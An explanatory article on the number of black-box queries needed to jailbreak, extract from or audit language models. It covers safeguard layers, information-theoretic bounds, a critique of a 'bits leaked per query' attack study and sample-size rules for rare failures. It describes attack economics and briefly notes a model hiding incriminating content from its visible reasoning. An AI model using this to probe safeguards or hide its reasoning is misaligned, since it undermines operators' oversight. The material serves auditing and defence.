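# How many black-box queries it takes to reveal an AI system's hidden failures

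## What a black-box query can and cannot show

Black-box testing means studying a system only through its inputs and outputs. In artificial intelligence, the system is often a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The tester often works outside the company that runs the model and cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal states. A query is one input together with its reply. Computer scientists use the word oracle for anything that answers chosen questions without showing how it reaches the answers, including spam filters and chatbots.

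Adversaries and auditors both send black-box queries in search of failures. An adversary wants the system to do something its operator forbids, such as explaining how to make a weapon. An auditor wants to know how often the system fails, or under what conditions. Both have a query budget, which is the number of queries they can make before they run out of time or money or are banned.

Black-box access is the least access a tester of a trained model can have. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast it with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect weights and internal states, and with "outside-the-box" access to documents about how the developer built and tested the system. *Access Denied* (2025) also describes a grey-box level, at which auditors get access to some of the inner workings. Casper and colleagues note that audits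 of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access, which they argue is too little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because each reply is evidence about the system people use and queries are easy to repeat. Both positions can be right, and neither settles how much a patient tester can learn from queries alone.

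### The layers of safeguards

A commercial chatbot's reply rarely comes from the language model alone, because operators add safeguards meant to stop harmful output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's own safeguards: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, here usually harmful or harmless.

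Trained refusal is the innermost layer. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the user receives the refusal as ordinary text. Older models declined in stock phrases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a program that searches for set phrases will miss some refusals. OpenAI trained its earlier production models either to comply fully or to refuse, but changed that approach with GPT-5.

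An input classifier checks the user's message and can block it before the model replies. An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paired the two in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the output together with the message that prompted it, since a text can look harmless until one knows what question it answers. It then added a first stage that needs less computation and escalates only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. To the user, an exchange that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared looks the same as one that was never flagged.

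What the user sees depends on the layer and the company. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms a refusal can take for developers who call its models from their own software. When a classifier intervenes, the response gives "refusal" as its reason for stopping. Input that fails a validation check produces an error code, and a refusal that the model itself writes is plain text with no marker. Google's signal can be less specific. In the Gemini API, the interface through which programs reach Google's models, the error code "safety" can mean either a blocked message or a blocked reply, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Google's *Process blocked responses* explains that developers on its cloud platform can tell the two apart, because a blocked message returns a stated reason and no answer field. A ChatGPT user may notice only a pause. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks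 for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a check that delays the response, which then either continues or does not appear.

A tester who records only "refused" cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped the prompt. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. On Anthropic's Opus 5, the company's classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of what a benchmark would report as the model's caution came from a separate program. Two of the six models had no classifier blocks. Without separate counts, a tester may credit the model's training for the work of a filter that the operator can quickly retune.

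### What a reply can carry

The poorest reply is binary feedback, one of two values such as blocked or allowed. It carries at most one bit of information, however long the message that drew it. A label is somewhat richer. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request, the response can name a policy area, for example cyber harm or biological harm, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out. Labels sometimes come with numbers: Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked reply with separate scores for the probability and the severity of each of four kinds of harm. Such a score tells the tester how far an input lies from the threshold, which a bare block does not. (These adjustable filters are off by default in recent Gemini models, and then no scores come back.)

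Testers often discard most of the information in a full text reply. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges the four into "refused" and "complied" for its main analysis. That makes counting easy, but a reply that gives half an answer may count as either.

More text does not guarantee that a failure will be visible. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely deployed language model that runs on users' own devices, and finds that its confident errors look the same on the surface as its confident correct answers. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers did provide a warning sign, but no easily computed signal from a single answer did. A tester therefore needs an independent standard of correctness.

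A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Some interfaces return these probabilities, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as distinct from the plain black box. The advantage of having numbers is easiest to see in a simpler model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), each query returns the log-odds of the prediction, a number that rises with the predicted probability. An auditor can therefore change one entry in a patient's record and measure the effect even when the final yes or no stays the same.

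Visible reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer, is potentially the richest feedback. Outsiders seldom see all of it. Anthropic, for example, returns either a summary of its models' reasoning or nothing, never the raw text. Visible reasoning can also become less useful even to those who can read all of it. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The ranking from binary feedback to visible reasoning therefore reflects how much information each type can carry, which is separate from how much of that information is relevant to a given failure.

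### Four tasks and one faulty filter

Suppose a bank puts a filter in front of a payments assistant. Every message has the form "send N dollars", where N is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the bank's published policy is to block every payment of 50,000 dollars or more. By mistake, the filter starts blocking at 50,100, so the 100 messages from 50,000 to 50,099 dollars get through when they should be blocked. A tester knows the policy and sees only "blocked" or "allowed" for each message.

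A tester who picks amounts at random, each equally likely, needs 10,000 queries on average to find a failure. A tester who suspects that mistakes occur near the limit tries the amount 50,000 first and finds a failure with one query.

**Estimating the failure rate.** The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution produces a failure. If all amounts are equally likely, it is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 random queries would then contain about 10 failures, give or take 3, so the estimate would be uncertain by roughly a third. The rate also depends on the distribution. If customers hardly ever send more than 5,000 dollars, the rate in real traffic is close to zero, even though the filter still has the same 100 holes.

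A long run of random queries without a failure can support a claim that failures are rare. The bank may want to tell a regulator that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages slip through. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random queries would be less than 5%, so a clean run of that length is fair evidence for the claim. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 queries without a failure. That claim is false for this filter, so a test of that length would almost certainly find a failure early on.

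**Reconstructing the rule.** If the tester knows that the rule is a single cutoff, each query can halve the range in which the cutoff lies, so 20 queries are enough to find it exactly. If the filter might block any list of amounts, the tester has to query all million messages. For AI models, this task is called model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters, or a working copy of it, from its answers.

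The 20 queries that reconstruct the rule here also accomplish the other three tasks, even though reconstruction sounds like the most ambitious of the four. Comparing the recovered cutoff with the policy gives all 100 failures and the exact failure rate under any distribution. Twenty queries were enough because the rule was already known to be a single cutoff, which none of the replies showed. Nobody has a comparably simple description of what determines whether a language model refuses a request.

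### Why an adversary can stop and an auditor cannot

An adversary usually needs only one failure. For a language model, this is typically a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Once a jailbreak works, the adversary can stop searching, and the untried inputs do not matter. Some adversaries want more, either a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, or a copy of the safeguard to study. Those goals take more queries, but the adversary can still recognise success and stop there.

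Finding one failure shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which was never much in doubt for a large language model. It is more useful to know how often the model fails and whether that rate is below a level that a regulator or customer can accept. To answer either question, the auditor has to draw conclusions about inputs they did not send. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on testing language models for unfair treatment of groups, therefore treats an audit as estimating a quantity with stated uncertainty rather than searching for failures. That describes fairness audits better than security work, where the auditor often acts as an adversary. But a security auditor who finds no failures still has to say how hard they searched.

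The auditor and the adversary also choose their inputs differently. A payment of 50,050 dollars may come up once a year in the bank's ordinary traffic, so an auditor who samples that traffic could honestly report a tiny failure rate. A low average failure rate offers no protection against an adversary, who chooses the input and can go straight to payments near the limit.

### Adaptive and fixed querying

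A tester can write the whole list of inputs in advance (fixed querying) or choose each input based on earlier replies (adaptive querying). Halving the range is adaptive, and it takes far fewer queries than a fixed list. To be certain of locating the bank's cutoff, a fixed list must contain all million amounts, because only a query at a given amount can distinguish a cutoff there from a cutoff one dollar higher. But adaptive querying saves almost no queries when failures are scattered without pattern, because the tester can't use the reply about one amount to predict the next.

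Where the queries fall can matter more than how many there are. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model audited small networks with 117 to 150 requests each. Three networks had a planted trigger, an input feature that switches on behaviour the network does not otherwise show. The language model found the trigger in one of them, and that depended on sampling densely within the window of inputs where the trigger acted.

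A fixed random list of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. An adaptive search focuses on prompts likely to fail, so it collects far more failures than ordinary use would, and its raw tally overstates the rate. Adaptive querying also works best when the system's behavior stays fixed, but deployed systems often change. After an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI can temporarily apply extra checks to every request from that account, so a reply may depend on what the tester asked earlier. Replies can also vary by chance. Jordan took harmless or merely controversial prompts that had been refused and sent them to the models four more times. About 10% of those tested on Opus 5 drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. The share varied widely with the scoring rule, and Jordan treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is large enough that a single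 "blocked" or "allowed" result is best read as one draw from a distribution.

### What counts as a failure

The same queries can give different results under different scoring rules. Jordan compared two ways of recognising a refusal: a search for typical opening phrases, and the agreement of two other models acting as judges. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the phrase search but 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. The phrase search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%.

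The number of queries per successful attack also depends on what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards, and they counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, or one per 53,000 queries. Only four of the attacks drew harmful answers to all eight questions, or one per 174,000 queries. Both figures come from the same queries, pooled over many testers, and neither is the number of queries a single adversary would need.

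## How much a yes or no answer is worth

Suppose a filter follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and a tester can ask only yes/no questions to find out which. If each question splits the remaining rules in half, the first answer leaves 512, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. If each question can test only one rule ("Is it number 417?"), the tester may need 1,023 questions. An answer to a halving question gives more information on average because "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

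### Counting in bits

Entropy puts a number on this. For an unknown whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With 1,024 equally likely rules, each term contributes 10/1,024, so the total is 10 bits. For a reply that is "yes" with probability p, the formula has only two terms:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A halving question has p = 1/2, and h(1/2) = 1. Ten such replies supply the ten bits.

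For a question about a single rule, the probability of a "yes" is p = 1/1,024. A "yes" is worth the full 10 bits. A "no" removes only one rule and is worth log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bit. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is about 0.011 bit.

The search takes about 512 questions on average and 1,023 in the worst case, because each "no" removes one rule and 1,023 rules have to be removed. Dividing 10 bits by 0.011 bit gives the wrong answer, about 895, because only the first reply is worth 0.011 bit. The value of a reply depends on what the tester already knows as well as on the system, so it rises to 0.020 bit when 512 rules remain and to a full bit when two remain.

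Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a reply reduces uncertainty about an unknown, here the filter's rule. It equals the entropy of the reply minus the entropy the reply would still have if the tester already knew the rule. If the rule fully determines the reply, the mutual information equals the reply's entropy. A filter that ignores the input and flips a coin gives replies with one bit of entropy, but their mutual information with the rule is zero.

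The answers to k yes-or-no questions can form at most 2ᵏ different sequences, however the questions are chosen, so identifying one of N possible rules with certainty takes at least log₂ N questions in the worst case. Both reconstruction counts for the bank's faulty filter follow from this bound. Finding a single cutoff among a million amounts takes at least 20 questions, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. An arbitrary list of blocked amounts could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists, so identifying it takes at least a million questions.

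Prior knowledge lowers the number of questions needed. If a tester gives one rule a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023, the entropy is 6 bits instead of 10. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, credit Claude Shannon with a strategy that takes, on average, at most one question more than the entropy, provided the tester may ask any yes/no question. This tester would therefore need at most seven questions on average.

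### Which questions a tester can ask

In practice a tester can only submit a message and see whether the filter blocks it, and cannot ask whether the rule is in the first half of a list. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls this kind of test a membership query. The learner names an element, and an oracle replies whether it belongs to the unknown set, here the set of blocked messages. A task's query complexity is the number of queries the best possible strategy needs in the worst case, and it depends heavily on which kinds of query are allowed.

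An input halves the list of candidate rules only if half of those rules would block it and half would allow it. When the rule is a single cutoff, the tester can always find such an input by picking the amount in the middle of the remaining range. Angluin's example of the opposite extreme is an unknown set that contains exactly one string of n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and any string the tester tries belongs to only one of them.

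To prove that no strategy does well here, she imagined an opponent who has not yet chosen the string and answers "no" to every string the tester tries. Each "no" rules out only the string just tried, so the tester has to try 2ⁿ − 1 strings, or 1,023 for ten digits. The same argument shows that identifying one of N candidate sets takes at least N − 1 queries in the worst case if every pair of sets overlaps in exactly the same elements. It also applies to rules that look harmless, such as "block the message if these ten yes/no features all have the right values", when the tester does not know the right values. A hidden trigger that responds to one exact phrase is a rule of this type.

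A richer kind of query can greatly reduce the number needed. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong. If the learner may propose any set of inputs as the rule, Angluin's majority-vote strategy needs at most log₂ N equivalence queries. The learner proposes the set of all inputs that most of the surviving candidates contain, so any counterexample rules out at least half of those candidates. In the one-string problem, the first proposal is the empty set, and the counterexample is the secret string.

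Auditors of commercial chatbots have no such oracle, because answering an equivalence query requires already knowing where the proposed rule is wrong. Angluin suggested instead testing the rule on randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples and accepting it if it passes enough of them. The accepted rule is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it is wrong on only a small share of inputs. For the one-string problem, the number of samples then grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ, but only because the goal is weaker. A learner who never draws the secret string and names a wrong one is still right about almost every input, so if the secret string is the dangerous one, an auditor using this method can miss it.

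Entropy arguments also work for more complicated oracles. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies a learner with restricted feedback and p possible labels. The hidden rule contains on the order of d log p bits, where d measures the size of the problem, and each reply reveals on the order of 1/p bits, so the learner needs on the order of dp log p queries. The argument is sound because the proof bounds the information in the whole sequence of replies, accounting for how each reply depends on earlier ones.

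A tester can also uncover a large secret quickly if they can check small parts of it separately. Attackers use padding oracles, which are one-bit leaks in encryption systems, to recover whole messages this way.

### When some answers are wrong

All the replies so far were correct. Suppose instead that chance flips each reply, independently, with probability q. A well-balanced question still has a reply with one bit of entropy, but h(q) of that bit is noise, which would remain even if the tester knew the rule. Each reply is then worth 1 − h(q) bits, and identifying one of N rules takes about

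log₂(N) / (1 − h(q))

questions. At q = 0.1, h(q) is 0.469, a reply is worth 0.531 bit, and ten bits take about 19 questions instead of 10.

| Share of replies that are wrong | Bits per reply | Questions to find one rule in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |

At 50% the replies carry nothing and no number of questions is enough.

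The strategy behind these figures keeps a weight for each candidate rule and never fully rules any out. After each reply, the tester multiplies the weights of the rules that agree with it by 1 − q and the other weights by q, then picks a next question that splits the total weight roughly in half. Dereniowski and colleagues proved that a search of this type needs log₂(N)/(1 − h(q)) questions, plus smaller terms that depend on how sure the tester wants to be. They also found two flaws in a 2008 proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim. That proof divided the total information needed by the expected gain per step and took the result as the expected number of steps, without enough justification. It also treated certain replies as independent, although the choice of question depended on earlier replies. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per query is still a good guide in this problem.

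Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the cost of a given level of confidence. If the tester accepts a final error probability ε, the number of above-or-below questions for a long sorted list is close to

(1 − ε) log₂(N) / (1 − h(q)) + 2 log₂(1/ε) / ((1 − 2q) log₂((1 − q)/q))

For 1,024 rules in order, 10% wrong replies and a 1% final error, the log₂ N part of the formula is 18.6 and the log₂(1/ε) part is 5.2, for a total of about 24 questions. The formula is exact only in the limit, so 24 is a rough figure for a list this short. A tester who instead used ordinary halving and repeated each of the ten questions until its answer was 99.9% certain would need about 50 replies. The weighted search needs fewer because it can move on from a doubtful answer and let later replies correct it.

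The number of queries therefore has one term for finding the rule and another for confirming it. The size of the list enters only through log₂ N and the required confidence mainly through log₂(1/ε), and the two terms have different denominators. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (2026) gives the same structure for locating a number from noisy answers. Information theorists have long known a version of it from Burnashev's work on noisy channels with feedback, the subject of *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability*.

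All of this assumes that each repetition of a question has a fresh chance of a correct reply. Repetition doesn't help if a filter misjudges the same message in the same way every time. A similar problem arises in sorting when each pair of items can be compared only once, so a wrong comparison can't be corrected. Gu and Xu note that no number of comparisons then makes it nearly certain that the whole list will be sorted correctly. Real safeguards seem to fall between fresh chances and permanent errors. When Jordan sent refused prompts to Opus 5 again, some drew mixed results. Repetition would have helped with those prompts but done little for the rest.

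### Repeating one noisy test

The log₂(1/ε) term is easiest to understand when the tester has one yes/no fact to settle and each reply is wrong 10% of the time. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Analysis* (1947). The tester starts at even odds. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the fact is true by nine, because a "yes" is nine times as likely if the fact is true as if it is false. Each "no" divides the odds by nine. The tester stops when the odds pass 99 to 1 in either direction.

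When one answer leads the other by two replies, the odds in its favor are 81 to 1, which falls just short. A lead of three gives 729 to 1. The lead grows by an average of 0.8 per reply (0.9 minus 0.1), so reaching three takes about 3.75 replies, which matches a lemma in Gu and Xu. An error of one in a million requires a lead of seven, which takes 8.75 replies on average. Each increase of one in the lead multiplies the odds by nine, so each extra digit of confidence takes about the same number of additional replies, and the total grows with log(1/ε).

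The relevant measure here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a reply shifts the logarithm of the odds. At q = 0.1 it is 2.54 bits per reply. The mutual information is only 0.53 bit, because it can't exceed the one bit of uncertainty in the unknown. The odds have no such limit and can keep growing long after the tester is nearly certain.

### A measurement on seven language models

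In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) applied this way of counting to attacks on language models. They proposed that an attacker who accepts a failure probability ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the mutual information between what the model reveals in one reply and the property the attacker wants to learn. If this bound holds, an operator could work out how much each extra kind of disclosure weakens security.

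The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini (labeled GPT-4 in the paper), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The three tasks were to recover the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, to obtain a harmful reply, and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. A harmful reply counted as a success if a separate moderation classifier flagged it, and recovered text counted if it overlapped closely enough with the original.

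Each attack ran under four levels of disclosure: the answer alone, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, the answer with logits (the scores a model converts into token probabilities), and the answer with both. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries. Only some attacks were adaptive, meaning they used the replies to steer the search.

According to the abstract, an attacker who sees only answers needs about a thousand queries. An attacker who sees logits needs about a hundred, and one who sees the full visible reasoning needs a few dozen. The main statistical test checks whether doubling the estimated leakage halves the number of queries, which would give a slope of −1 when the two are plotted on logarithmic scales. A small p-value below indicates that the adaptive slope differs from −1.

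| Model | Slope, adaptive | p-value, adaptive | Slope, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

For adaptive attacks the slopes are strikingly close to −1, and for fixed querying they are nowhere near it.

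### Where the theorem fails

The theorem is supposed to hold for any unknown and any strategy, so we can check it on a simple case. Suppose a fair coin has already landed and the reply states which side is up. The reply carries one bit, and a single query gives certainty. But at an error of 1%, the theorem requires seven queries, because log₂(100)/1 is about 6.6.

The theorem still fails when replies are noisy. If each reply about the coin is wrong 10% of the time, I is 0.531 and the theorem requires 13 queries, but five are enough because the majority of five replies is wrong in only 0.86% of cases. Wald's test needs fewer than four queries on average.

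The mistake is in one step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, by which the uncertainty left at the end is at least the initial uncertainty minus the information gained. They add that, for an error of at most ε, the uncertainty left is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the information gained is at least log₂(1/ε). These premises imply only that the information gained exceeds the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). For a coin and a 1% error, this lower bound is 1 − 6.6, which is negative and so rules nothing out. A later version, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, moves an assumption about independence but repeats the theorem and this step unchanged.

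The proof also wrongly assumes that no later query reveals more, on average, than the most informative query at the start. Consider a file of 10,000 random bits behind one of 1,024 equally likely access codes. A query names a code and a position in the file, and the reply is the bit at that position if the code is right and "no" if it is wrong. The tester may also ask only whether a code is right. At the start, no query reveals more than 0.011 bit on average, so the proof's reasoning implies that recovering the code and the file takes almost 900,000 queries. A tester who tries the codes one by one and then reads the file needs at most 11,023, because each reply reveals a full bit once the code is known. An adversary who finds a universal jailbreak is in a similar position, because the system now answers queries it used to refuse.

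### The bound that does hold

Fano's inequality gives a correct limit when the task is to identify one of N equally likely possibilities. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest of the information-theoretic tools for proving that a task is impossible, and arguably still the most versatile. After the final guess, the remaining uncertainty has at most two parts: whether the guess is right, which is worth h(ε), and, in the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 possibilities is true. If no reply can carry more than I bits, whatever the tester has already learned, then

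number of queries ≥ (log₂ N − h(ε) − ε log₂(N − 1)) / I

For the coin at a 1% error, the bound is 0.92, so at least one query is needed. For 1,024 rules and error-free binary replies, it is 9.8, so at least ten are needed. As ε shrinks towards zero, the bound approaches log₂(N)/I rather than growing without limit.

Kaneko and Baldwin derive a slightly looser form of this for the case of many possible hidden strings, ((1 − ε) log₂ N − 1)/I, assuming that replies are independent once the unknown is fixed. They then replace it with log₂(1/ε)/I whenever that is smaller. The replacement is still a valid lower bound in those cases, but it no longer depends on the size of the secret. A random string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 64 holds 600 bits. With replies worth one bit each and a 1% error, the original formula gives a lower bound of 593 queries, while the simplified one gives seven.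 They still describe the simplified formula as tight for strings as well.

For some tasks, log(1/ε) is the right quantity. One is Wald's repeated noisy test, where the number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) divided by the divergence. When replies are close to coin flips, the divergence is about four times the mutual information, so dividing by the mutual information I instead gives a figure that is too high but scales correctly with the noise. If 40% of replies are wrong, for example, log₂(100)/I gives 229 queries, while Wald's test takes about 60. As the noise disappears, the divergence grows without limit while the mutual information stops at one bit, so log(1/ε)/I no longer tracks the number of queries the test needs. Kaneko and Baldwin use Wald's test to argue that an attacker can reach their bound, but they treat the divergence and the mutual information as equal to within a factor of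 two.

Locating a number to within a fraction ε of its range also takes log₂(1/ε) yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, but here ε is the precision of the answer, not the chance that it is wrong.

### What the experiments support

The flaw in the proof does not invalidate the measurements. The slopes are evidence that, for these adaptive attacks, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. They do not test the factor log(1/ε), which affects the line's height but not its slope. No adaptive attack beat the bound, but that does not confirm it, because an inefficient attack would stay above the line even if a better one could cross it.

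Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage by training a neural network to predict how the visible output relates to success, computing three standard lower bounds on the mutual information, and keeping the largest. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, describes these figures as approximations. Underestimating the leakage by the same factor everywhere would not change the slope, but missing a larger share of the information at some levels of disclosure than at others would distort it.

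It is also unclear what the network measured. The study defines success as a fixed function of the model's reply, so anyone who sees the full reply can already tell whether the attack succeeded, and logits or visible reasoning cannot add any bits about that. They can still help an attacker choose the next query, which is probably why they lowered the query counts, but the mutual information in the formula does not measure that benefit. For harmful replies, the unknown is a yes/no flag, so the leakage can never exceed one bit, and the study's advice to keep it below one bit per query sets no limit for that task.

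The inverse relationship could also arise even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. If one query in a thousand succeeds, the success flag has an entropy of 0.011 bits and an attacker needs about a thousand queries. If one in a hundred succeeds, the entropy is 0.081 bits and the attacker needs about a hundred. The entropy is about seven times higher and the number of queries ten times lower, which gives a slope of about −1.2. This does not match the reported values exactly, but it is near −1.

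Some of the reported statistics also seem inconsistent. The study states that every adaptive slope is statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, yet the value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039. That matters little by itself, because the study describes each p-value as the smallest from the separate tasks, and among some twenty tests about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. The high values are harder to explain. The smallest of three independent p-values would reach 0.978 by chance only about once in 100,000 times, so the description may be wrong. The setup also assigns DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini only to the harmful-reply task, but the results describe every model's slope as an average over three tasks.

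The contrast with fixed querying is weaker evidence than it looks. The fixed attacks did not use the logits, so the experiment's design guaranteed that disclosing more information would not reduce their query counts. Any attacks that reached the 2,000-query limit would also have flattened the line.

The reported query counts vary between and within sources. The Kaneko and Baldwin abstract gives "about a thousand" queries when only answers are revealed, while the paper's conclusion and the MBZUAI article give "thousands", which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000. The results section says revealing both logits and reasoning reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten, while the conclusion says ten to a hundred. The individual counts appear only as points on logarithmic charts. Still, these attacks needed far fewer queries with richer feedback, which gives operators a reason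 to consider withholding token probabilities. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen describe particular attacks on particular models, and a better attack could need fewer queries at every level of feedback.

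## Sampling for rare failures

When a system fails once in a thousand queries, each reply carries only about a hundredth of a bit of information on average, because nearly every reply is the expected "no failure". A tester with no theory of where the failures are can still draw inputs at random and count the failures.

### How many tests it takes to see one failure

Let p be the failure rate on some stated distribution of inputs. One random test shows no failure with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that m tests all come back clean is

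(1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.001, a set of 1,000 tests comes back clean 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs (1 − p)ᵐ to be no more than 0.05, which means

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2.9957/0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests. At p = 0.01, the tester needs 299, a number Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of tests needed is roughly 3/p.

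| Failure rate | Tests for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests, but detecting a failure that is ten times as rare requires ten times as many.

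### The rule of three

The same formula, read backwards, gives the meaning of a clean run. Suppose m tests have found nothing. The tester looks for the highest failure rate U that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − U)ᵐ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m on the failure rate when m tests produce no failures. For 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the limit is about 0.6%. For 2,100 prompts, it is about 0.14%. The 95% means that the method gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time, not that this particular model's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

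The obvious estimate of a failure rate, failures divided by tests, is zero after any run without failures, whether of ten tests or ten million. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 medical article in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

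Even one failure increases the number of tests needed to support a given limit on the failure rate. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two and 17,000 with ten. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying control programs that learn by trial and error, reports that supporting a limit of 5% at 90% confidence takes about 45 trials with no failures, and that the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. It suggests adding trials only while certification still looks feasible, which requires a stopping rule chosen in advance.

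Testing for many kinds of failure at once also takes more tests. Twenty separate 95% limits do not together give 95% confidence that all twenty hold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends dividing the permitted error among the limits. With twenty categories, each limit then has to hold with 99.75% confidence, and the number of failure-free tests needed to establish a limit of 1 in 1,000 grows from 2,995 to 5,989. The number only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

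The formula assumes that m counts independent draws from the distribution of interest, and published zeros often don't meet that condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in developers' documents. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and in a Gemini report each task had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. Thirty attempts at one task reveal a lot about that task but little about others, so m in the rule of three can't be 30 times the number of tasks. The rule also can't be applied to a reported "0%" with no denominator, which may be a small number rounded down.

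### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit shows whether a rate is below some threshold. Kaur instead measures how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another twice as high. With 520 clean prompts and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, which barely shifts the odds. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

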